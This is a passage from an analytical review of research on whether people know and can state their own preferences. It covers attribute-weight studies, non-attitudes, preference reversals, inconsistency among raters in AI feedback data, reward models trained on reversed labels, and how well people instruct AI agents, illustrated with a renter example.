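People can also appear to lack self-insight because of how researchers question them. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies reconstruct a person's policy twice, once from their choices and once from their own description, and that a mismatch may come from a failure in either. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included other doctors' policies. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one researchers had fitted to their prescriptions,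 which suggests that the descriptions can be at fault. Perhaps doctors find it unnatural to think of their prescribing as a list of weights.

### A hundred choices between homes

Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 watched somebody else's. They recruited Americans online and matched them to the national population by age, race and gender. In two studies, people chose between imaginary homes to rent, and in a third they chose between real films. They each made 100 choices, and each time they saw a table comparing two options on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. They had to wait seven seconds before answering. The people choosing films then had to watch the trailer for one of their picks, so their choices had at least a small consequence.

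Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones that had mattered, and named the one they had used most. They also read a description of each shortcut and said whether it matched how they had chosen. The researchers combined these answers into one set of reported weights, so that nobody was scored as less accurate just because a question didn't suit their method of choosing.

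To find out how each person had actually chosen, the researchers fitted six methods to their choices. A person could give attributes graded weights, equal weights or all the weight to one, and could compare amounts or only note which option was better. The fitting procedure penalised flexible methods because they can fit almost any set of choices. The researchers tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they knew. It recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts more than 80 per cent of the time.

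| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, using only each person's top three attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who named their exact method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

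These correlations are much higher than those in most earlier studies, but the first row overstates how well the people choosing homes knew what they had weighed. About half of them used a single attribute, compared with 15 per cent of those choosing films. Someone who always picks the largest home gets a perfect score for saying "size", which requires little self-knowledge. The correlations fall only slightly when these single-attribute users are excluded. They also remain fairly high across each person's top three attributes, so people knew more than which attributes they had ignored.

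People knew less about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified it correctly, well above the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing, but most still got at least part of it wrong. Someone can know that size mattered most to her without knowing whether she compared square footage or only noticed which home was bigger.

The average correlation in the home study was higher than most decision scientists expected. The researchers described the study to 147 of them who hadn't heard of it and asked them to predict the figure. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80, the highest prediction. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average guess of 0.32. The group's prediction that 36 per cent of participants would name the method correctly was almost exactly right.

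### Choosers and paid observers

People might still report accurately by inferring their reasons from their own choices. Someone who chose the larger home 90 times could work out that size mattered. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired each chooser with an observer, who saw every pair of options and the chooser's decisions and was offered a bonus for correctly reporting how the chooser had decided. This is a harder test of the chooser than Nisbett and Bellows used, because their observers never saw the job applicant's file.

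The choosers were more accurate than the observers, even though they weren't paid for accuracy. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and by 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Choosers were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to name the exact method. The observers' correlation for homes is still high, so an outsider who sees 100 clean choices can learn much of what the chooser knows.

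The rest of the choosers' advantage need not come from introspection. A chooser may remember earlier house hunts, or may have a theory about herself, such as that she would hate a small home. The researchers doubt that these explain the gap, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. They also found that observers of a similar age, race and background to the chooser were no more accurate than other observers. This second check is weak, because two women of 40 from the same city may have different theories about their own tastes.

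Another possibility fits Moran's account of how people know their intentions. Over 100 similar choices, many people probably settled on a rule early on, such as "go for the kitchen, unless the traffic is terrible". They would then know the rule because they made it up, without having to detect it. This still counts as knowing how they chose, but it suggests that people will report less accurately on choices they make only once and without a rule, as the renter did when she signed her lease.

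### Who is accurate, and when

The instructions also helped. Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, although they did not say that they would ask about it later. Few people pay that kind of attention while viewing a flat. Real flats also don't come with a table of nine attributes, and people probably find it harder to notice that they are using an attribute nobody has named.

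The researchers consider their figures a lower limit on people's accuracy, because any fault in their models adds noise and makes people look less accurate. That seems right for this task, but people may be less accurate about decisions in ordinary life.

Accuracy also varied widely between people, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Part of this variation is probably noise, since each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes. The researchers tested traits that might explain the rest, including attention, reasoning ability, experience with the kind of choice, and how well people thought they knew themselves, but none predicted accuracy. So if the renter tells the agent that she knows herself very well, the agent should not trust her reported weights more for that reason.

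People's confidence in a report may not help much in judging its accuracy. Cash and Oppenheimer asked people how sure they were that their stated weights were right. The average answer was about 80 out of 100 for homes, jobs, romantic partners and colleges, and 78 for pop songs, where their reports were less accurate.

### Less flattering results

The same two researchers reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about parents. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), about 1,600 people made 14 choices, each between three imaginary high schools that differed in graduation rate, test results and other attributes. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was around 0.5. In 16 to 21 per cent of choices, the two sets of weights implied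 different schools. Parents of teenagers did no better than a general sample, and the researchers concluded that people did not know how much weight they had placed on the attributes.

The correlations of 0.5 and 0.80 measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean people were less accurate. Morris and colleagues correlated the weights across the nine attributes for each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer correlated the weights across people for each attribute. If every parent cares most about crime and says so, each parent will look accurate on the first measure. That doesn't help on the second, which depends on whether the parents who say they care unusually strongly about crime actually do. It is therefore harder to do well on the second measure by repeating what everybody thinks.

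Nobody could score 1 on this measure either, because 14 choices are too few to pin down a person's weights exactly. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated parents whose choices followed the weights that people had stated, and even these scored only 0.69 to 0.79. So real parents scored well below what was possible, but well above what they would have scored with no self-knowledge. In the study of homes, jobs, partners and colleges, real people scored 0.48 to 0.51 and simulated ones 0.59 to 0.65, but the difference was statistically significant only for homes. The gap is clearer in the share of choices that would have changed, which was 14 to 17 per cent for real people and 6 to 7 per cent for simulated ones.

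Farber (2026), a student thesis, reports even lower accuracy. Of 471 people who made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, only 12.9 per cent gave the top rank to the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11 per cent expected from random guessing. But the most important of nine attributes is hard to identify from 27 choices between two options. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed they needed many, so some of Farber's mismatches may be due to errors in the fitted weights.

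Even imperfect reports of what people weighed can predict their later choices almost as well as their earlier choices do. Cash and Oppenheimer had 239 people choose between homes on one day and again a day or two later. Weights fitted to the 14 choices each person made on the first day predicted 83.6 per cent of the second day's choices, and the weights people had stated on the first day predicted 81.5 per cent. Guessing among the three homes would be right a third of the time. The predictions from stated weights also drew a little on people's choices, which the researchers used to work out which size or commute each person liked best.

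The stated weights were also more stable, correlating at 0.76 between the two days, compared with 0.47 for the fitted weights. The fitted weights were less stable largely because people did not apply their preferences consistently. So when the stated and fitted weights disagree, the fitted weights do not always better predict what the person will do next.

Knowing their own weights seems to help people only a little in choosing what they will enjoy. In another of their experiments, people chose between three pop songs from descriptions and then listened to all three. Only 40 per cent had picked the song they enjoyed most, and those who knew their weights better were not significantly more likely to have done so. Among people who had picked the wrong song, those who knew their weights better tended to miss out on slightly less enjoyment.

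### Attributes on the list and influences off it

These results can be reconciled with the stocking experiment, in which almost nobody accepted that position had affected their choice. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes they had listed in front of people, while the stocking experiment asked about position, which nobody thought of as something that makes stockings good.

The formula for choosing between flats shows how the two fit together. Suppose the renter slightly favours whichever flat appears on the right, and that this is worth an amount b to her:

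P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_right − V_left + b)))

If the two flats are identical, their values cancel out and only b is left. With β at 5 and b at 0.1, she takes the one on the right 62 per cent of the time, for no reason she would recognise. The same bias matters less when she chooses between flats A and B. She takes A 87 per cent of the time when it is on the right and 71 per cent when it is on the left, and rent still decides most of her choices. She could report her weights for rent, size and light perfectly without knowing that b exists.

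The stocking experiment removed every difference except position, so it could measure only b. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, showed the two options in random order so that a preference for one side would not distort the weights, and they excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80 per cent of the time. That makes sense for measuring weights, but it means their study couldn't show whether people know about influences like position.

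The distinction doesn't explain why the women who judged the job applicant misreported how details in the file had affected their liking for her, even though they had those details in front of them. But each woman saw only one version of the file, while the people choosing homes saw every attribute vary 100 times. Liking someone may also be harder to explain than choosing a home. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less accurate, or less honest, when their choices involve social biases.

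People can also misjudge the weight of an attribute that is listed for them. Cash and Oppenheimer gave some people an overall grade for each school from a made-up ratings website. The grade accounted for 12 to 17 per cent of the weight in their choices, but they estimated only 6 to 12 per cent. They may have been reluctant to admit how much they had relied on someone else's judgement, or may not have noticed.

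Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that would combine the two kinds of evidence. It would use subtle visual cues, which can change how people weigh attributes in ways they would be unlikely to guess, and then ask people how they weighed them. If people could report the change correctly, it would be hard to attribute their accuracy to general theories about how people choose.

An agent could run a rougher version with the renter by showing her the same flats in a different order, or with photographs taken on a sunny day, and seeing whether her choices changed. If they did, it would have found an influence missing from both her fitted weights and her account, even if that account is right about rent, size and light.

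## Whether there is a settled preference to report

If the renter's choices change when the agent shows her the same flats in a different order, she may have misjudged what she wants. Or she may have had no settled preference between those flats, in which case looking inward more carefully would not help her. Researchers have studied this possibility since the 1960s, first in voters and gamblers, and recently in people who rate AI systems' answers.

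### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, examined surveys that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. People's answers in one survey were a poor guide to their answers in the next. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did, whereas if people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted less well. This pattern is what we would expect if some people held fixed views and the rest answered more or less at random.

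Converse tested this with a deliberately crude model, in which everyone either has an opinion that never changes or picks an answer at random each time. Suppose 100 people answer the same yes-or-no question in two surveys, and only 40 have an opinion. Of the other 60, about 30 will change their answer and about 30 will repeat it by chance. So about 70 people look consistent, although about 30 of them have no opinion.

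The model then predicts the answers to the third survey. The 30 who changed must all have been guessing, so their second answer should not help predict their third. Of the 70 who looked consistent, about 55 should give the same answer again. On one question, about the government's role in electric power and housing, the real answers fitted the model almost perfectly. On the other questions the fit was looser, and a few people seemed to have really changed their minds.

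An answer from someone who has no opinion is called a non-attitude. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They may still be sincere, because people can easily mistake the first thing that comes to mind for their opinion.

Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came instead from vague survey questions, because a person with a steady, moderate view can answer a badly worded question either way. John Zaller later proposed that people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. A survey can't easily distinguish someone who is torn in this way from someone who has never thought about the matter, because both will give different answers on different days.

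### A pair of bets

Random answers at least tend to cancel out over many people. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, whose review of reported weights came up earlier, described an inconsistency that doesn't. They offered people pairs of bets like these:

| | If you win | If you lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
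| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The average for the safe bet is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the average for the long shot is calculated the same way. Many people who would rather play the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet, but would sell it for $3.80 and wants $5 for the long shot. Her prices imply that the long shot is worth $1.20 more to her, but her choice implies that it is worth less, so no single ranking of the two bets fits both.

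In the first experiment, nearly three-quarters of participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation. The usual account is that someone setting a price in dollars starts from the $16 prize and doesn't adjust far enough down, while someone choosing between bets focuses more on the chance of winning. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that it was an artefact of the experiments, but they reproduced it instead.

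The person with the two bets may know her own mind each time. She wants the safe bet when she is choosing, and $5 seems to her the right price for the long shot.

People who judge AI answers also either score them one at a time or choose between them. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators on a graduate computer science course do both with the same answers. An annotator's two verdicts on a pair matched 60 per cent of the time, or 88 per cent if "no preference" counts as compatible with preferring either answer. In the remaining 12 per cent, the annotator had chosen one answer and given the other a higher score.

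For comparison, two different annotators choosing between the same pair gave the same verdict 59 per cent of the time. By that strict measure, people agreed with themselves across formats hardly more often than they agreed with each other within a single format, though they did somewhat better on looser measures. The mismatches with the bets leaned one way, but Dsouza and Kovatchev do not report that theirs did, so many may be ordinary noise. They also deliberately left "quality" undefined.

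### Preferences put together on the spot

In 1995 Slovic argued from findings like these that people often have no complete ranking of their options stored in memory, and that when someone asks for a preference they put one together from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Such a constructed preference can depend on wording alone, as when people choose differently after hearing that 90 per cent of patients survive than after hearing that 10 per cent die.

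Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the idea with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as they are, the second calls them as he sees them, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Most of the experiments on self-knowledge assume that people are like one of the first two umpires, in that they already have a preference or reason and report it well or badly. Slovic thinks people are often like the third, and form the preference or reason only when asked for it.

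The renter may be like the third umpire, with no settled preference between light and rent until she is asked for one. If the agent asks how many more pounds a month she would pay for a brighter flat, she thinks about money and names a small sum. If it shows her photographs of two flats and asks which she would take, she may choose the sunny one, even though the extra rent is more than the sum she named.

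A preference that someone constructs while answering a question is still a preference, unlike a non-attitude. Suppose a person choosing between flats gives different answers when the question is worded differently. If Moran is right that people can know their minds by making them up, she knows what she wants each time. But an agent can't safely assume that her answer to one question also applies to a different one. Wording probably won't make her prefer the darker of two otherwise identical flats. It matters when she has to trade one good thing against another and has never settled how.

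### Four kinds of rating

Developers who use RLHF generally take a rater's click to be a record of what the rater prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they should check this before worrying about how to combine different people's preferences. They sort ratings into four kinds:

| Kind of rating | What lies behind it | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | Leave it out or give it less weight |
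| Constructed preference | A judgement that depends on what the question brings to mind | Ask better questions, and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a firm one | Train on it |

A single rating looks the same whether it reflects a settled preference, a non-attitude or a constructed preference, so the proposal is to ask again under slightly different conditions. Repeating the identical item later tests for non-attitudes. Rewording it without changing its meaning tests for constructed preferences. Reversing the order of the two answers catches people who just pick the first one they see. Researchers can also compare a rater's judgements on different items that involve the same value.

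The simplest version is to repeat some of the items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of them in a $5,000 project would add $250 to the cost. They suggest leaving at least 20 items between the original and the repeat, so that people don't simply remember their first answer.

### How often people contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked to AI models and scored the answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent in PRISM (20 per cent), and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent).

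The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because the pairs mostly share a prompt but not an answer, and giving different scores to different answers isn't inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent had identical answers, and in only 44 did the answers also come from the same model.

Ghafouri and colleagues read the 44 and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a model's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer might seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

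The researchers selected all 44 cases for inconsistency and do not say how many identical items people scored consistently, so the cases can't show how often people are inconsistent. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to care about the item, and they could imagine none for greetings. I am less sure, because PRISM often shows people several models' replies to the same opening message, and a plain "Hi there!" might deserve a 10 beside three livelier greetings and a 100 beside three broken ones.

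The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. According to the researchers, the two prompts in four of these pairs differ in how harmful they are, so a difference in score is often correct. The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they give a better measure of inconsistency. For these three, 16.7 per cent of 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5 per cent for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24 per cent for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0.

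Even this doesn't show that the wording caused the changes. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so some of these people might have changed their scores just as much with identical wording. The raters also may not have seen the two reactor requests as equivalent, since on average they rated the one that mentions "ignoring alarms" 15 points higher than the one about maximising power output.

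### The labels that flipped

The most quoted result in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6 per cent of prompts. To get it, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each rater. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

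A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across all the prompts. The researchers read this as a sign of weak or missing preferences. The ratio is a strange measure of consistency, because a theme can include both innocent and dangerous prompts. Someone who rates a general question about privacy law at 5 and a request to stalk a neighbour at 95 is paying attention, but the gap raises her ratio.

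They then split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five people at a time, and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11 (7.3 per cent). The 18.6 per cent appears to be the sum of these two figures. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters accounts for only 11.3 percentage points of it.

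The paper also reports that filtering shifts average ratings by 13 points, but 13 points is the difference between the two groups' averages. If the groups are the same size, dropping one would shift the overall average by about 6.5 points.

Some flips would have happened whichever raters the researchers removed. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, and on a prompt that splits people almost evenly, losing any 50 raters could change the majority. The paper doesn't report a comparison with randomly chosen halves, which would show how many of the 17 flips come from inconsistency.

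The more consistent raters judged prompts to be more harmful on average, so the choice of raters probably affects the labels. Their stricter verdicts aren't necessarily correct, though, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would produce better reward models.

### What asking twice cannot show

Consistency tests miss anyone who is wrong in the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Suppose a developer wants to know which answers comfort people in distress, and a rater always picks the ones with the most facts. She will pass every test of repetition, rewording and order. Her preference is real, but she is answering a different question from the one the developer meant. To find this out, someone has to ask her how she understands the word,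 or check whether groups of raters diverge on particular items.

People can also pass by luck, like the 30 guessers in the model of voters, or because they remember their earlier answer.

The tests can also fail people whose preferences are settled. With her fitted weights, the renter had an 80 per cent chance of choosing flat A over flat B. If the agent asks her twice and she answers independently each time, she will contradict herself 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time, even though her weights for rent, size and light stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in three-quarters of cases may have a weak preference worth training on. They want to distinguish such people from those who have no preference and those who are reacting to the wording, but repeating a single question can't do that.

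### A swap after the label

Developers sometimes ask raters to explain their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether this is a good way to check that a preference is real by applying the choice blindness experiment to AI feedback. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of these choices, the next page showed the rejected answer under a heading saying they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to justify the choice.

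Participants made no explicit objection to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. One participant chose an answer explaining why people associate Venus, the morning star, with Lucifer. The page then showed a worse answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

As with the swapped photographs, some of these people probably noticed the swap. Nine who had raised no objection described it in a questionnaire afterwards, and some justifications fitted the person's original answer. People could object only by writing in a box meant for their reasons, and the study did not count criticism of the answer on the page as detecting the swap.

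Wu argues that it makes no difference whether people noticed the swap, because someone who notices and says nothing still produces a corrupted label. This seems wrong, because the participant had already clicked on an answer before the swap, and a developer would normally train on that click. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the clicks were mistaken. The experiment shows that a fluent justification doesn't verify a label, because people will justify the opposite label almost as readily.

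Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used training dataset. People found it only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. If a similar bug reversed human labels, asking the raters to explain their recorded choices would probably not expose it.

### Training on reversed labels

Wu also trained reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after reversing anywhere from none to half of the labels. Wu chose these shares rather than measuring them in raters, so we can't infer from the 91 per cent in the first experiment where real datasets fall in that range.

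Training adjusts a reward model's scores to fit the labels. It uses the same rule that turned the renter's values into choices, with scores in place of values and β set to 1. Wu measured the preferred answer's average lead in score over the other answer, in pairs the models had not seen. Reversing about 16 per cent of the labels halved this lead for a small model, and reversing about 33 per cent halved it for a larger one. But accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, fell by less than one percentage point when 10 per cent of the labels were reversed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

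Reversing labels at random shrinks the preferred option's lead, but the model still ranks that option first as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Suppose people prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time. The rule then gives A a lead of 2.2. If 16 per cent of the labels are reversed at random, A wins only 77 per cent of the recorded comparisons and its lead drops to 1.2, but the model still ranks it first. Accuracy hardly changed partly because the rankings hardly had to change.

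Real models learn imperfectly, though, and some rankings did change. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, the small model ranked 11 per cent of test pairs differently from its uncorrupted version, and with 30 per cent reversed, 20 per cent. Wu then used the models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less picking improved the answers. With half reversed, picking gave no improvement, as expected when the labels are random, but the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to pick from.

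Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the narrowest leads did far more damage than reversing those on the 30 per cent with the widest. Wu finds this worrying because people are least sure about close calls. But a rater who can't decide between two answers will split her labels on close calls rather than get them all backwards, and split labels fairly reflect that the answers are nearly tied.

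### When preferences are stable

Much of what people say they want is stable. The home-buyers in the previous section reported similar weights from one day to the next, and most people gave similar harm ratings to the reworded prompts. The best evidence on when to expect stability comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), in which people decided which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The 404 people in the analysis each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

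On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight features listed, such as years on the waiting list or number of dependants, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly divided. People who considered more features were also less consistent. People who took longer to answer, perhaps because they found the choice hard, were slightly less consistent too.

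These people may be more consistent than most, since the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or dropped out early. The patients were also imaginary. But if ratings of AI answers were as inconsistent, and every departure counted as a reversed label, the upper end of that range would halve the lead in Wu's smaller model. Many of the departures would be in close cases, where neither answer is clearly a mistake.

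Ghafouri and colleagues add that ratings are more trustworthy when raters all understand the question the same way, already have a view, and fill in a form that doesn't distort that view. They think that many ordinary comparisons between a good answer and a bad one meet these conditions, but that questions about harm, politics or emotional support often don't.

By these standards, the agent can rely on the renter to prefer the brighter of two flats at the same rent, or the cheaper of two equally bright ones. It should be more careful with her answer about how much extra rent an hour of sun is worth, especially if she has never had to decide that before. The agent could reasonably check by asking her for a price on one day and a choice between two flats on another. If her answers conflict, it could show her both answers and let her decide, without assuming either one is her real preference.

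Her answers may also change for good reasons. Some of the people choosing between patients came to rely more and more on the feature they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have been working out what they thought, or just getting tired. If the renter changes her mind about light after spending an hour in a dark flat, the agent should probably follow her later answer. If she changes it at midnight on her fortieth comparison, the earlier answer may be better. The agent can't tell from her choices alone which has happened. It could ask her why she changed her mind, but she may not remember doing so, just as the students who had switched sides on busing remembered having held their new opinion all along.

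## Putting preferences into words for an AI agent

Even if the renter has decided how much extra rent an hour of sun is worth to her, she still has to explain this to the agent, and people know many things they struggle to put into words. Most people can recognise a friend's voice on the phone, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

If a user writes poor instructions, an AI agent can't tell whether she didn't know what she wanted or knew but couldn't put it into words. Better wording helps only in the second case.

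### Thirteen choices or a paragraph

Ellis and Huang, who gave the example of the traveller with the long layover, compared written instructions with choices as ways of telling an AI agent what someone wants. They had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as $3 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $4. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. People could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Their bonus payments depended partly on what the agent chose, so they had a reason to write carefully.

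Finally, everyone made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, and each copy received different information about the person.

| What the agent had to go on | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's choices on easy questions | 68% |
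| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The instructions and all 13 choices | 72% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

An agent that knew nothing about the person could already predict 65 per cent of the answers, because people agree on many of these lotteries. Adding the person's instructions raised that by six points, and adding their choices raised it by nine. The three-point gap is less than half a question out of 13, but it means the instructions helped the agent about two-thirds as much as the choices did.

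Two choices did as well as the instructions, provided they came from the harder questions. The renter's choice of flats illustrates how so few can be enough. Suppose the agent thinks the weights she reported and the weights fitted to her choices are equally likely to be right, so it asks her to choose between the earlier flats A and B. She has an 80 per cent chance of taking A, the cheap, dark one, if the fitted weights are right and a 40 per cent chance if the reported ones are. If she takes A, the odds in favour of the fitted weights rise to 2 to 1, and a second choice like it raises them to 4 to 1.

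An easy question doesn't help the agent work out which set of weights is right. If one flat is both cheaper and brighter by half the scale, she has an 88 per cent chance of taking it under either set.

### Could they not say it, or did they not know it?

Ellis and Huang think people's instructions fell short because people struggled to put their preferences into words. Their main evidence is a set of instructions written by Claude. They gave Claude the information each person had seen, including that person's 13 choices, and the same request to write instructions. An agent that read only Claude's instructions did about as well as one that saw the choices.

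So a written description can contain nearly all the useful information in the choices, and the agent can understand it. The instructions people wrote must have left something out. They averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, predicted 74 per cent of choices when it read Claude's descriptions, which suggests that Claude wasn't simply writing in a way that suits Claude. The descriptions GPT-5.4 wrote itself were no more useful than people's, so describing someone's taste in lotteries is hard for some AI models too.

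These results don't show that people knew the preferences they failed to write down. Claude inferred each person's preferences from their choices, as any observer could. Someone who had never noticed that she avoids lotteries with a chance of winning nothing would also have written poor instructions, however good she was with words. Others may have stopped writing after a minute. The experiment makes it unlikely that the agent's reading of the instructions was the main problem, but it doesn't show whether the instructions fell short because of wording, self-knowledge or effort.

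A recognition test might separate them. The researchers could show each person Claude's descriptions of her and of somebody else, and ask which was hers. If she picked correctly and said "yes, that's what I meant", she probably knew her preference but had lacked the words for it. People might not pass, since the British doctors in the earlier study of prescribing did no better at recognising their fitted policy than their stated one.

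Ellis and Huang found that the gap depended on how complicated people's preferences seemed to be. Suppose someone prefers a certain $3 to an 80 per cent chance of $4. If both chances shrink to a quarter of their size, the options become a 25 per cent chance of $3 and a 20 per cent chance of $4. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, she should still choose the $3, but many people switch to the $4. The researchers gave people four opportunities to depart from the theory in ways like this. Words and choices worked about equally well for people who never did, while choices did better by about seven points for people who did all four times.

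Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more to explain, because they would have to describe how they treat probabilities as well as how much they value money. That is plausible, and it would make their preferences harder for them to understand and to put into words.

### When everyone has the same goal

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, avoided this problem by telling people what to want. Each participant wrote instructions for an AI agent to haggle over a used Toyota, once as the buyer and once as the seller. If the negotiation failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A sale at $19,500 was therefore worth $1,500 to the seller and $2,500 to the buyer, and a failed negotiation was worth nothing to either. Participants received larger bonuses the more their agents gained, and they could run as many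 practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

Some people's agents still did much better than others'. The traits the researchers measured in the writers explained about 17 per cent of the variation in results, and embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, explained 63 per cent. Using better models made little difference. According to *Agentic Interactions*, results varied at least as much between agents as between people who negotiated with each other directly. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". In notes from a talk on the paper, the bad instructions set strict limits, such as a maximum price, and the good ones are richer.

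Everyone in this experiment knew the goal, so it is better evidence than the lotteries that people differ in how well they instruct agents. But instructions for haggling also need a strategy, and a poor negotiator might clearly describe a bad one. Bargaining skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because some personal characteristics were associated with better results in direct negotiations but worse results through an agent, or the reverse.

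The renter could have both kinds of difficulty. She has to describe her own taste if she asks the agent to find her a flat. If she also asks it to bargain with the landlord, it may not need to be told that she wants to pay less, but an instruction never to go above £1,100 could still do harm.

### How well could any agent do?

When an agent predicts 74 per cent of someone's choices, some of its errors may not be misunderstandings. The score counts every mismatch with a later choice as an error, but people don't always repeat their own choices. Ellis and Huang never asked anyone an identical question twice, so they couldn't measure how high a perfect agent would score, though their results give some hints. The agent given all 13 choices was right 99 per cent of the time on easy questions and about 70 per cent on the rest. An economic model fitted to each person's choices scored 75 per cent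 overall, which is not significantly better than the agent.

Four of their hard questions came from *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), in which 80 students answered each question three times, with other questions in between. Depending on the question, 39 to 51 per cent of the students changed their answer at least once. Almost nobody did so on easy questions.

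These figures allow a rough estimate of the limit. If a student's three answers to a question aren't all the same, two of the three pairs disagree. About 46 per cent of students changed their answer on an average hard question, so two answers from the same student disagreed about 30 per cent of the time (two-thirds of 46 per cent). A student's earlier answer would therefore have predicted a later one about 70 per cent of the time. On hard questions, Ellis and Huang's agents scored 69 per cent with choices and 66 per cent with instructions.

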